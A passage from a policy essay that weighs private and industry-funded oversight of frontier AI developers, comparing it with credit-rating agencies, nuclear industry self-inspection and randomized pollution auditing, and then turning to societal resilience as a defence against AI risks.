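Officials can judge private regulators by their results when harms are frequent. They could, for example, compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under two private regulators and drop the worse one. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If one regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1% chance, the second regulator still has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. By then it may have won most of the market by charging lower fees. Hadfield accepts that the model's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity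 of government" to regulate the private regulators, so government would still face the knowledge problem when overseeing them.

California considered a version of this in 2025, when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. The bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits. Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, supported the bill, but it stalled in committee. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model than to Ball's, because it would have required the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

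### A watchdog that the industry pays for

The R Street Institute would give government a smaller role. It favours "private ordering", in which companies, clubs and users make and enforce their own rules, and warns that public regulation crowds out these arrangements. The people who build and use a particular kind of model know most about it, as Hayek would have expected. A private body that vouched for unsafe models would also lose its credibility and then its customers. That is a good argument about customers, but strangers who might die in an engineered pandemic aren't buying anything, so a private body can lose their trust without losing business.

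Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a single government-backed body to oversee AI. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for and must obey, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A Lawfare contributor had suggested this model for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June.

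Hassabis set out his version in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Models behind the frontier would be exempt. The body could even coordinate a slowdown.

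Fortune (2026) reported that Altman and Musk called the proposal thoughtful, and that Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei also supported it. Stigler would have found this agreement suspicious, since the companies already in the market would be funding the body that decided which new models could enter it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can cut off its funding, but a frontier AI body might depend on five or six companies for its money.

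Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped the watchdog would be working before the end of the year. But Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against it. A draft executive order also failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned to launch their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors, but nobody had said how it would enforce the standards.

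The White House and several leading companies agreed on a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

| | Ball | Hadfield and Clark | Hassabis | The three companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
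| Number of overseers | Several | Several | One | One |
| Duty to take part | None | From the start | Once the tests have proved themselves | None in law |
| Who supervises the overseer | A government commission | Government | Federal government | Nobody outside the industry |
| Why a developer would comply | Protection from lawsuits | Penalties for staying out | Access to the American market | Reputation and pressure from the others |

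### Moody's and the nuclear inspectors

The R Street Institute lists credit-rating agencies among the private bodies that already do this kind of work. They are the hardest case for its argument, because before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that they later had to downgrade.

Investors once paid for ratings, but from about 1970 the agencies charged the issuers, who could take their business elsewhere. Moody's income from rating complex securities rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the crisis. Competition seems to have made ratings less reliable. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. Moody's and Standard & Poor's also survived the loss of credibility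 that R Street relies on. Both paid large settlements, kept their official recognition, and together with Fitch still issue more than 90% of ratings.

Defenders of private oversight can fairly reply that government was partly to blame for the rating agencies' failures. Many financial rules required banks and funds to use ratings from recognised agencies, so the agencies had customers however bad their work was. But much of the value of the certificates in Ball's scheme would also come from the law, since a developer would want one for the safe harbour even if it learned nothing from the audit.

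Private oversight has succeeded in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, many on loan from other plants, regularly visit and grade each site, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. The industry's insurer has used the grades to set premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990.

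The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more meltdown might have closed every plant in the country. Ball's revocation rule is meant to create the same shared fate by law. But conditions in nuclear power were unusually favourable, because most of the companies had local monopolies and lost nothing by teaching one another, whereas AI developers compete fiercely. The federal regulator was also becoming stricter, so the institute doesn't deserve all the credit. Rees thought the institute's influence depended on the backing of a regulator that could shut a plant down.

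### Who pays the overseer, and who can frighten it?

Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, and may be harder. They can pay for better experts, and one that takes bribes or misses its targets can lose its licence and therefore its whole business, while a failing public agency usually keeps its budget.

The government's threat to close a private regulator is credible only if the government can accept the consequences. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, which left four large firms to audit most of the world's big companies. When prosecutors caught KPMG, one of the four, selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled, partly because they feared losing another firm. The United States has only five to ten frontier AI developers, so it may have room for just two or three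 private regulators. Closing one would then leave much of the industry without oversight.

Ball would require staff to sell shares in AI companies and would limit how many of them could come from the industry. He also expects philanthropists to help pay for the private bodies. Their money would make the bodies less dependent on developers' fees, but a body that developers can leave still has to please them. Donors also have their own aims. A foundation that wanted AI development to stop could fund a very strict body, though few developers would join it under a voluntary scheme.

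Politicians could also pressure the commission, some of whose members the president would appoint. An administration at odds with a developer, as Trump's was with Anthropic in 2026, could threaten the licence of the body that certified the developer. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Independent standard-setters and auditors would need authority that the White House couldn't withdraw.

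The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists persuaded the state to change the rules for a random half of the factories. The state assigned their auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less. An AI law could copy this cheaply, but a public authority would have to assign the auditors. Random assignment would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield is counting on to produce better tests, unless the private bodies competed for licences or research grants instead.

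### Making the world harder to hurt

All these schemes are meant to make developers safer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means limiting the damage when someone misuses AI or a system fails, for instance by fixing insecure software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new diseases early. The three consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the timing of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, there is time to build these defences.

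Resilience works whichever model an attacker uses. Suppose criminals attempt 100 serious cyberattacks a year with AI and 10 succeed. A safety rule makes the regulated models refuse 30 of the attempts, but attackers retry 20 of them on a foreign or open-weight model, so 90 attempts go ahead and 9 succeed. Better software that halves the success rate would cut successful attacks from 10 to 5 without anyone regulating a model. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that restricting powerful AI to a few companies can make society more fragile, because so much then depends on those companies' security.

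The policy also gives a regulator less power to abuse. Officials who fund disease monitoring can waste the money, but they can't use it to punish an AI company or keep out its rivals. Kapoor and his colleagues urge institutional reform as well as resilience.

Companies will pay to protect their own computers, but nobody can restrict a pandemic warning to people who have paid for it. Most resilience is therefore a public good that governments have to fund, and Healy and Malhotra's study found that American voters did not reward this kind of spending. Governments sometimes fund it anyway, as Britain has done with a biosecurity laboratory.

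Whether resilience can replace oversight of developers, and how far, depends on the danger. Resilience is most useful against threats that people already know how to resist, such as hacking and disease. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence soon has less reason to rely on resilience, because a system that is better than people at finding weaknesses could also look for them in the new defences.
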